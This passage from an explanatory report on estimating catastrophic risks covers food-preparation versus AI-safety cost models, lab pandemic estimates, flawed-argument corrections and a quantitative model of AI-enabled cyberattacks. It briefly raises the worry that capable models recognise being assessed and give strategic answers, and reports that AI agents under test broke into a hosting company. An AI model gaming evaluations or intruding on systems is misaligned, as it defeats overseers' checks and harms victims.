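The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for some of these, including 86% and 95% for the 100 millionth dollar. The advantage shrinks as spending grows because the model assumes that the first dollars buy the most valuable preparations. People had spent less than $1 million on preparing the foods. AI safety was then getting about $10 million a year, but the modellers valued an extra dollar for it as if the field had already received $3 billion, the total they expected it to reach.

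### What 98% confidence rests on

A result of 98% means that the foods were the better investment in 98% of the simulated draws. That figure is the real probability only if the model's structure and ranges are right, and most of the important ranges came from opinions.

The opinions came from eight people, out of 32 specialists surveyed by ALLFED, an organisation that researches these foods. Two of the eight were among the paper's four authors, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. The questions also assumed that the foods would help, since they asked by what percentage preparation would reduce the harm. Denkenberger and colleagues disclose all of this and say that it probably favours the foods. Two of the four authors had also published on AI safety, so not all of their interests favoured the foods.

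Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by setting inputs to the pessimistic end of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead on average. For the next dollar spent, this took three changes in the survey version and five in the expert version. In the survey version, the chance of nuclear war had to fall to about 0.005% a year, the harm from a 10% food shortage to 0.005% of humanity's potential, and the benefit of preparing for nuclear war to 3%. For this reason, they call the conclusion robust within the assumptions of the model.

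If each input had an independent 5% chance of being that bad, all three would be that bad in only 1 case in 8,000. But two of the three came from the same eight people, and someone who is too hopeful about these foods will probably exaggerate both the harm they could prevent and how much of it they would prevent. In the expert version, one person chose all five inputs. The errors could therefore share a cause, and the chance of several inputs being wrong together could be far higher than 1 in 8,000.

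The test also did not change the inputs in the AI half of the model. That half assumes that doubling safety work would avert between 0.1% and 10% of bad outcomes, with an average of 3%. Raising this figure from 3% to 10% would more than triple the value of AI safety research, so fewer changes to the food inputs might then be enough. The modellers did not test the confidence figures in this way, but they expected that it would take fewer pessimistic inputs to push them below 50%.

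The model also treats nuclear war and an AI disaster as independent, though a war that destroyed civilisation might prevent anyone from building AGI. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the uncertainty outside the model is larger than the uncertainty inside it. The AI inputs date from 2022 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to where to spend the next dollar today.

Measuring harm by the loss of humanity's long-term potential is a value judgement. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that the field's most influential definitions of existential risk depend on an unusual view of what the future is for. They write that these definitions count a world where people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years, but without major technological progress, as a catastrophe, just as they do extinction. Few people would rank those two outcomes together.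 The objection matters less for this comparison, because the foods also rank above AI safety when measured by lives saved in the present generation. The paper making the comparison gives a cost of $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved for food shortages of 10%, and $16 to $12,000 for AI safety. However, the first range comes from an earlier study by Denkenberger, so it is not an independent check.

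### The risk of a pandemic from a laboratory

Two estimates of the same risk can differ much more than the two versions of the food model. Some scientists alter dangerous viruses in the laboratory to learn what would make them spread more easily. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US government paused new funding for such work on several kinds of virus in October 2014 while its advisers reviewed the danger that an altered virus might escape.

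Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that danger with a simple chain:

chance of a pandemic per year = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection then spreads widely

They took the first number from records of infections in high-security laboratories. The chain gave a chance of 0.01% to 0.1% a year for each laboratory, and they estimated that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. This led to an expected loss of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year for each laboratory. (The lower figure combines the smaller death toll with the higher probability. With the lower probability it would be 200.)

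A second set of records, from an American research institute, gave a chance of 0.05% to 0.6% a year for each worker. For a laboratory with ten workers, that is 50 to 60 times the first estimate. The choice of accident records therefore made a large difference to the estimate, even without any dispute about the method.

Ron Fouchier, who had led a well-known experiment on bird flu, disputed Lipsitch's figures as soon as they were presented at a meeting in December 2014, saying he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones. The next year he published his own estimate, using the same chain. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report that the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10 million. If that gap is measured from the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, Fouchier's figure is below one in 10 billion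 a year.

Both sides multiplied the same kinds of numbers, so the gap between their estimates must come from the inputs. Fouchier argued that estimates based on old accident records have to allow for rising safety standards. The dispute is therefore largely about which laboratories resemble the ones doing this work. An analyst can use the recorded accident rate if they are like the average high-security laboratory, but if their extra precautions set them apart, the analyst has to reduce the rate for each precaution and multiply the reductions together.

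Suppose a laboratory has seven extra safeguards, such as better suits, vaccinated staff and quarantine after an accident, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all seven fail in one accident out of 10 million, and a risk of one in 1,000 a year becomes one in 10 billion. But suppose that in one accident out of 100, a single cause defeats all of them, perhaps because a worker doesn't notice the exposure and goes home. The safeguards then reduce the risk only about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. Adding a 1% chance of a common-cause failure therefore makes the estimated risk about 100,000 times higher.

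Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures have the advantage of being based on actual infections, although these occurred in laboratories with other germs and weaker precautions. Fouchier knew more about the precautions, but he had an interest in continuing the work, and no record of accidents is long enough to support a figure as low as his. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 after it adopted criteria for deciding which experiments to fund. Officials could apply the criteria without settling which estimate was right.

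### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very low estimate raises a more general problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out with a formula. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The chance that a reader should believe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

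Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. The first part of the sum is about one in a billion and the second is one in 10 million. The total is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The report's number then hardly affects the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who spoke about the dangers of physics experiments mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the total would still be one in 10 million. The correction makes little difference for common events. If a model puts the chance of a flood at 10%, a one in 1,000 chance of error changes the total by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

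Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw separately in three places. The theory may be inadequate, the model may be a poor application of it, or someone may make a slip in the calculation. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a slip of this last kind, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. If an analyst is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.5% sure of the arithmetic, the chance that all three are sound is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.4%, which leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw.

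One could object that the two new numbers are guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to get accurate values for them, and the result depends heavily on both. Each calculation in the table starts from a reported risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
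| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 900 million |

The second row is Ord and colleagues' example. There is some evidence for the first column. They cite an estimate, based on an analysis of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so one in 10,000 looks too optimistic, at least for medicine. Physics may do better. There is hardly any evidence for the second column, because it represents how dangerous the world would be if the best available argument about the danger were wrong.

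Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can generally raise or lower an estimate, but that it raises one near zero because almost any other value would be higher. Estimates near 100% fall for the same reason. If the food model has an 80% chance of being sound, and 50% is the best guess otherwise, its 99% estimate falls to about 89%. Sandberg worked on both papers.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce doubt about it. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This works only if the arguments don't share a cause of failure. Two safety studies that rely on the same theory do share one, because an error in the theory would undermine both.

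The formula can change a ranking as well as a single estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a figure of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, so a ranking by published estimates would put a pandemic from Fouchier's laboratory below it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's calculation is flawed and, if it is, accepts Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, one in 10,000. The laboratory's risk becomes about one in a million a year, a thousand times the asteroid figure. The asteroid estimate also needs a correction, but probably a smaller one, because it relies on well-tested physics and surveys of the sky.

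This gives alarming estimates a lot of influence, whether or not they deserve it. A reader who gives a 1% chance to a crank's claim that the risk is one in ten ends up with a risk estimate of at least one in 1,000, however good the opposing evidence. The Board's method for ranking explanations of Soviet behaviour had a similar weakness. Someone still has to decide which alternatives deserve even 1%, which the formula can't determine.

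### Choosing among the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of catastrophe and rated the ten methods behind them. The table shows seven of those methods.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chains and past frequencies | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
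| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large existing model | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

No method is best on every criterion, and the methods that are easiest to use do worst on the other criteria. This helps explain why 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. The reviewers want researchers to use structured elicitation more often. In this method, specialists explain their estimates to one another and then revise them.

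These ratings are also informal judgements, and some were based on little evidence. For example, nobody had yet used a Bayesian network to study extinction risk. The high ratings for large models are valid only if someone adapts the models well, and the retracted climate study shows that one bad set of figures can spoil an elaborate calculation. Beard and colleagues complain that researchers across the field keep repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. For instance, one widely cited figure for supervolcanoes is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it too pessimistic.

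Past frequencies are a poor guide to the likelihood of catastrophes that would kill everyone. No one would have survived to record such an event, so its absence from history is only weak evidence that it is unlikely. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates ignore this problem.

Officials who find all of these methods too demanding may turn to a risk matrix, but a matrix can rank catastrophes in the wrong order, as Cox warned. Suppose a matrix rates any chance below 1% a year as low, a death toll between 1 million and 100 million as severe, and a higher toll as extreme. Catastrophe A has a 0.9% chance a year of killing 90 million people, so it scores low and severe. Catastrophe B has a 0.01% chance a year of killing 150 million, so it scores low and extreme. The matrix ranks B first, although A's expected loss is 810,000 deaths a year and B's is 15,000.

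The matrix would also give the same likelihood score to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for one laboratory and to Fouchier's, since both are below 1%. Officials would think the experts agreed, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 10 million. Writing down a rough probability and death toll for each catastrophe takes little longer than choosing a label, and it lets others see which number they dispute.

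## Estimating the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Criminals already use AI systems in cyberattacks, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails. The companies that build these systems have to decide which new abilities need safeguards first. Most of them test what a system can do and add safeguards once it passes a set level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test score is only an input to a risk model. The harm also depends on how many criminals use the system, whom they attack and how well the victims can defend themselves.

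In December 2025 researchers, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, published a way to estimate that harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that experts could see where they disagree.

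### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The modellers first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The example lists in Murray and colleagues allow 560 combinations. To narrow these down, the modellers favour attacks with a historical record, drop unrealistic ones (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded defence targets) and look for attacks in which AI would help. The nine scenarios in the cyber study range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapon designs. All nine have human attackers, and the modellers measure all harm in dollars.

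In the second step, the modellers split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. An attack succeeds only if every necessary action succeeds, so they multiply the chances of success for each action, much as Rasmussen's team multiplied chances for a reactor's safeguards.

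Next they estimate the harm without AI. One scenario concerns ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. For attacks on small and medium-sized firms by professional groups of about ten people, Murray and colleagues calculate:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

The inputs are rough because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Security companies' figures for the average ransom payment differed by a factor of five. The modellers checked part of their result against an outside figure. Ransoms make up about $20 million of their total. They believe roughly 3,000 people do this work, and if all of them earned as much per head as the attackers in the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year. A company that traces such payments counted $813 million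 in 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, though the same company supplied some of the evidence for one of the inputs.

A cybersecurity expert also reviewed each scenario's figures. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test was small, but few of the modellers in earlier cases tried anything like it.

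### From a test score to a change in risk

The fourth step links each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. The cyber study uses two. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking contests, which its makers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has about 40 real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. It doesn't rank them by difficulty, so the modellers did, with the help of a language model.

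Neither benchmark covers everything an attacker does. For example, no task tests whether an AI system can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. The modellers linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because it includes encryption tasks, and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They admit that this is a poor match.

The study's setting for current AI is based on systems available in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, had by then solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted. The best BountyBench score the modellers used was 12.5%, for an older OpenAI system, and they thought newer systems would probably do better. Cybench scores had been rising quickly, from 12.5% for a leading model in May 2024 to about 20% in early 2025. A year later, the setting for current AI is out of date. The study's other setting, an AI system that can solve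 even its hardest tasks, is probably now the better guide, at least for Cybench. But once real systems reach that level, neither the benchmark nor a risk model that depends on it can measure further improvement.

The fifth step is to estimate how each factor changes as AI improves. No data link Cybench scores to the number of ransomware gangs, so the modellers used expert elicitation. They asked specialists to imagine an AI system that can solve a particular task and all the easier ones, and then to estimate, for example, the chance that a gang using it would get into a firm's network. For each estimate, the specialists gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again.

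Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to make estimates for the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, then repeat all 50 estimates. Their discussion shows how much the answers depend on knowledge that no benchmark contains. Some expected better AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that the main barrier for newcomers is gaining a reputation and acceptance by an established group, not technical skill. One such group had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

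The process was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. They gave it five invented personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity and asked each for estimates and reasons. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

### A Bayesian network with three nodes

The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, the diagram of factors joined by arrows described in the opening section. In an invented example, the three factors, or nodes, are the attacker's AI system, whether the attacker gets into the victim's computer network, and whether the attacker then locks the files. Arrows run from the AI system to the other two nodes, and from getting in to locking the files.

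| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers who have it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of locking the files after getting in | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of locking the files without getting in | 0% | 0% |

An attacker with strong AI completes both steps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and one with weak AI 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The average is 34%. An analyst who ignored the arrows from the AI system would multiply the average success rates of the two steps, 50% and 50%, and get 25%. This is too low because strong AI makes both steps more likely to succeed, like the shared cause that disables several pumps at once. The error grows with the number of steps. With five steps like these, the correct answer is about 16% and the simple product is 3%.

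A network can also work backwards from an effect to its likely cause. If a firm discovers an intruder, the chance that the intruder has strong AI rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that they will lock the files is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

Murray and colleagues use simpler networks. They fix the AI system's ability at one level, and each step then depends on that level and on whether the previous step succeeded. This lets them calculate how often the whole attack succeeds, but not answer every question like the firm's. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws, taking all the values in each draw from a single expert so that one person's high estimates are not mixed with another's low ones.

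### What the simulations produced

AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in the scenario where an amateur diverts invoices, because AI can help research victims and write emails tailored to them. The expected harm was higher still with an AI system that could solve the hardest test tasks. The next table gives the language model's results for ransomware against smaller firms. Each cell shows the most likely value, followed in brackets by the range containing 90% of the simulated values.

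| | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Yearly harm | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The most likely harm nearly doubles between the two columns, but the top of the range in the first column is about 200 times the bottom. Someone who saw only the two most likely figures would greatly overestimate how much the modellers know.

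The table also shows why simulation is useful. Multiplying the most likely chance of success at each step with AI of October 2025 gives the attack about an 11% chance of success, but the most common result in the simulation is 1.6%. The ranges for the early steps extend much further below the best guess than above it, and one or two low draws are enough to make the product small. The earlier figure of $102 million without AI came from multiplying best guesses, so its closeness to $103 million does not mean that AI made no difference.

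To find which factors drove the changes, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of each factor's proportional change. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, harm rises eightfold, and this method attributes a third of the rise to the first factor and two-thirds to the second. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main one, partly because the language model predicted that more frequent attacks would attract the police. Within an attack, AI tended to help most with getting in, running harmful programs and doing the final damage, but this varied widely.

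In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected harm fell when attackers used AI. The language model's reasons were that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The modellers also found a less interesting explanation. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the ones in the baseline, and for quantities such as damage they calculate the mean as:

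mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values are 10, 100 and 1,000 at baseline, and 50, 110 and 200 with AI. The most likely value rises by 10%, but the mean falls from 235 to 115 because the highest value is so much lower. Some of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may therefore come only from the language model's overconfidence. A defender who ranked the nine scenarios by these results could wrongly put espionage near the bottom.

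### Human and language-model estimates

The language model's estimates can be compared with the human experts' only for ransomware against smaller firms, the one scenario that the experts worked on. For the chance that a step succeeds, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together to estimate total harm, so halving the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage makes the total one-eighth as large. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the language model's.

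It is not clear whether the humans' estimates or the language model's are closer to the truth. The humans' average depends heavily on a few very high estimates, and some of their answers were odd. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The language model sometimes estimated less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, although its instructions said that the more capable system could solve the easier tasks too.

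The language model's five personas also agreed more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates were right, because all five personas were the same program. By the formula used earlier for regions of one country, five estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

Using AI to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates, and its own Cybench score helped to define what current AI could do. If its training text understates what AI systems can do, its estimates of the harm from them will probably be too low. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious worry in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. More capable systems may recognise when someone is using their answers to assess them, and may then give biased or even strategic answers.

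Nothing in the cyber study suggests that this happened. Murray and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for the low estimates, that the language model treated success at contest puzzles as weak evidence of success in real attacks. Some of the human experts had the same doubt, and it is reasonable. But eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect, so readers cannot check whether the language model's estimates are also much lower there.

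Jackson and colleagues do not want to rule out language models, because few people know both AI and cybersecurity well and their time is expensive. They recommend human oversight and tests against known outcomes. Such tests would help with ordinary errors but would be less useful against strategic answers, since a system could answer accurately on questions with known outcomes and differently on the rest.

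### A network built around a threshold

The report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares this method with an alternative design. The alternative is also a Bayesian network, but it is meant to show whether the risk has crossed a limit at which a government or company has promised to act, for example by pausing a system's release or ordering an audit. California's SB 53, for instance, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

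As with insurers' perils, the choice of measure can change the ranking. An AI system certain to cause $200 million of damage in a year has a higher expected loss than one with a 10% chance of causing $1.5 billion, but only the second could exceed a $1 billion limit.

The ranges in the cyber study describe uncertainty about the harm in an average year, not how bad a single year could be, so they do not settle such a question, even though some extend above $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a few disastrous attacks may account for much of the damage and recommend modelling these separately.

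The threshold network includes the conditions that together make an attack dangerous, rather than following one type of attack step by step, and it has separate nodes for defensive measures. This makes it better suited to assessing whether defences are keeping up. But arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers adapting to a new defence and defenders then responding in turn. It also needs a probability for every combination of a node's causes, and there are few past attacks from which to estimate those probabilities.

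### The case for fewer parameters

More detail might make either design more realistic, but many of the workshop's experts doubted that the data could support it. Each new parameter may be correlated with every existing one, yet most current models assume that all parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing harmful programs is probably also good at hiding them.

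Fixing the AI system's ability at one level solves only part of this problem in the cyber study. Murray and colleagues note that more attackers will probably try a method if it is more likely to succeed, but their model leaves this out. Suppose there is an even chance of facing either 10 attackers who each have a 2% chance of success or 30 who each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is (0.2 + 3)/2, or 1.6. An analyst who multiplies the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gets 20 × 6%, or 1.2.

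Modelling every correlation would require more estimates from the same few experts, and errors in those estimates could outweigh the gain. The workshop report therefore favours models with fewer parameters, but each parameter then covers more. In the cyber study, for instance, an expert gives a single probability for an attacker's moves from one computer to another, although the attacker may need many such moves and each may make the next one easier. Murray and colleagues concede that the expert has to keep all of this in mind at once. With a simpler model, people may therefore have to account for the interactions themselves, and they can handle only about four related variables.

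Murray and colleagues describe a further drawback of adding detail. An expert who estimates how often a spy agency gets into a network can draw on everything they know about past attacks. If the modeller splits the question into particular methods, they may leave one out, and different experts may imagine different attacks. The modellers therefore stop splitting a factor when people know its outcome better than its causes.

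### Opponents who adapt and attacks nobody listed

Each scenario in the cyber study is a static model of one kind of attack on one kind of target, but real attackers and defenders keep changing what they do, sometimes within hours. One security company's survey found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Modellers could add the defenders' responses or simulate both sides, but this would require more parameters. They could also update simple models often, though the workshop's experts feared that the field has too little money and staff to keep up.

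The list of scenarios is also incomplete. The modellers favoured attacks with a historical record, which made them less likely to include new kinds. Murray and colleagues thought this acceptable because unfamiliar attacks, such as those by AI agents, would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. In July 2026, within that period, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the nine scenarios covers this attack because they all assume a human attacker.

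Because so many scenarios are missing, the workshop's experts suggested treating totals from such models as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to deserve funding, but not that a system is safe to release. Leaving out scenarios can only make the total too low, but the study also assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve, which both push the estimates up. The total is therefore a lower bound only if the included scenarios are not overestimated.

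### Checking the estimates against events

Nobody can test these models against the catastrophes that worry people most, because none has happened. Ordinary cybercrime does provide some outcomes to check them against, which is more feedback than the KGB's analysts had. Murray and colleagues suggest re-examining a model if it predicts ten times as much damage and yearly totals do not rise.

But the feedback is weak for smaller changes. Ransom payments fell by about 36% in 2024 even while AI was improving, so other causes can easily hide a moderate effect. Records of attacks also rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As criminals use AI more routinely, analysts will find it harder to estimate what attacks would have cost without it, so the baseline will also become a guess.

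Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Analysts can run a sensitivity analysis and see whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model that fails these checks is too fragile to use, but a model can pass and still be wrong, since the checks cannot reveal a missing scenario or an error that all the experts share.

### Agreement on rank without agreement on size

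Jackson and colleagues reply to much of this criticism in the workshop report. Two models may give very different estimates of total damage but both show that one measure helps more than another, and they argue that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. They therefore recommend using several models with different assumptions, as epidemic forecasters do with ensembles.

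The cyber study's arithmetic partly supports this argument. Within one scenario, the harm is the product of four factors, so a measure that halves the number of attackers halves the harm whether the total is $10 million or $1 billion. An error in the total therefore doesn't change the ranking of the measures, which depends on how much each one would reduce each factor. The study did not estimate those reductions.

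The argument is weaker when the measures differ in cost. In a hypothetical example, two models agree that measure A prevents more damage than measure B, but A costs $50 million a year, B costs $5 million, and there is only enough staff for one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage each year | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Damage prevented by A | $30 million | $250 million |
| Damage prevented by B | $20 million | $100 million |
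| Gain from A after its cost | −$20 million | $200 million |
| Gain from B after its cost | $15 million | $95 million |

Both models rank A first for damage prevented, but A is the better choice only if the second model is right, because under the first it costs more than it saves. For the same reason, officials need totals as well as rankings when they choose which scenario to guard against, such as ransomware attacks on small firms or sabotage of the electricity grid.

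Agreement between two teams is weak evidence if both used the same benchmarks, consulted the same few experts and left out the same attacks, just as it is between two safety studies that rely on the same theory. Before relying on it, an official should ask what the teams did differently. Their agreement is better evidence if one used human experts and the other a language model, or if they started from different lists of attacks.

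## Experiments on people who work with a model's advice

An official who receives a model's ranking can follow it or override it by rejecting or changing it. Psychologists have tested how well people make this choice since the 1950s. They mostly use tasks such as predicting students' grades or patients' diagnoses, because they can learn the true answer soon enough to check whether the person or the model was right.

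### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with fixed formulas as ways of combining facts about a person. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's warning that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a severe mental illness. Meehl thought it was too early for a strong general claim.

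By the 1990s, close to 140 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, on subjects from football results to liver disease. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that barely half a dozen favoured the expert even slightly. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average across 136 studies. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6–16%. The two did about equally well in many of the studies, but a formula costs much less to use than an expert's time.

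Dawes and colleagues describe a study of real parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. An interviewer met each prisoner, rated the risk of further crime and made a recommendation to the parole board. About a quarter of the prisoners it released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or disappearing. No rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

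Neither method predicted much. The comparison is also a little unfair to the interviewers, because nobody could observe how the prisoners who stayed in jail, who presumably had the worst ratings, would have behaved if released. But the board released 85% of the prisoners, so the missing cases probably explain only part of the gap.

### Why a crude formula wins

The formulas in these studies were mostly weighted indexes, which add up weighted scores. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that their success hardly depended on the choice of weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies.

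| What was predicted | Average judge | Formula that copies the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
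| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Dawes and a colleague produced the random weights by deciding only whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction and choosing the size of its weight at random. Equal weights beat the average judge in every row and beat fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, because fitted weights are reliable only with perhaps 15 or 20 past cases per factor.

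A formula's main advantage is that it applies the same weights every time, while a person's weights change with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Suppose an expert's predictions would have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome if she were perfectly consistent. If inconsistency adds as much random variation to her predictions as comes from the real differences she detects, the correlation falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. To remove this variation, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's past judgements and used it in the judge's place. In all five studies, these copies did better on average than the judges (third column). But formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies, so the judges had contributed little beyond knowing whether each factor raises or lowers the outcome.

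Different weights also tend to give similar rankings. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the scores 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.8.

The ellipses are a surprising case because their values consisted entirely of interactions. The experimenters scored each ellipse on size, shape and greyness and set its value at ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the three scores. A formula that added the scores, without any interactions, still reached 0.97. Adding gets the broad order right because a higher score on any factor always raises the value, whatever the other two are. For example, the scores (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 3) have values of 12, 11 and 27 and sums of 6, 6 and 9.

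Many catastrophes do not meet that condition. A reactor's core can melt if the grid fails and the backup generators do not start. If the generators are certain to start, the chance of a meltdown by that path is zero, however often the grid fails. A fault tree would correctly give zero because it multiplies the two probabilities, but an index that added the two dangers would still give the plant a fairly bad score.

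Dawes's result also concerns rankings rather than absolute levels. He argued that most social choices are comparisons, such as choosing the best students from a group of applicants. The KGB's program compared a single score with a fixed critical level, so the choice of weights could determine whether the score reached that level.

People still have to decide what goes into a formula, and Dawes thought they were good at it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They scored each biopsy on nine features and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' nine scores predicted survival, but only modestly. The doctors had seen the right things under the microscope but could not combine them well, as the experiments on interacting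 variables would suggest.

### The broken leg

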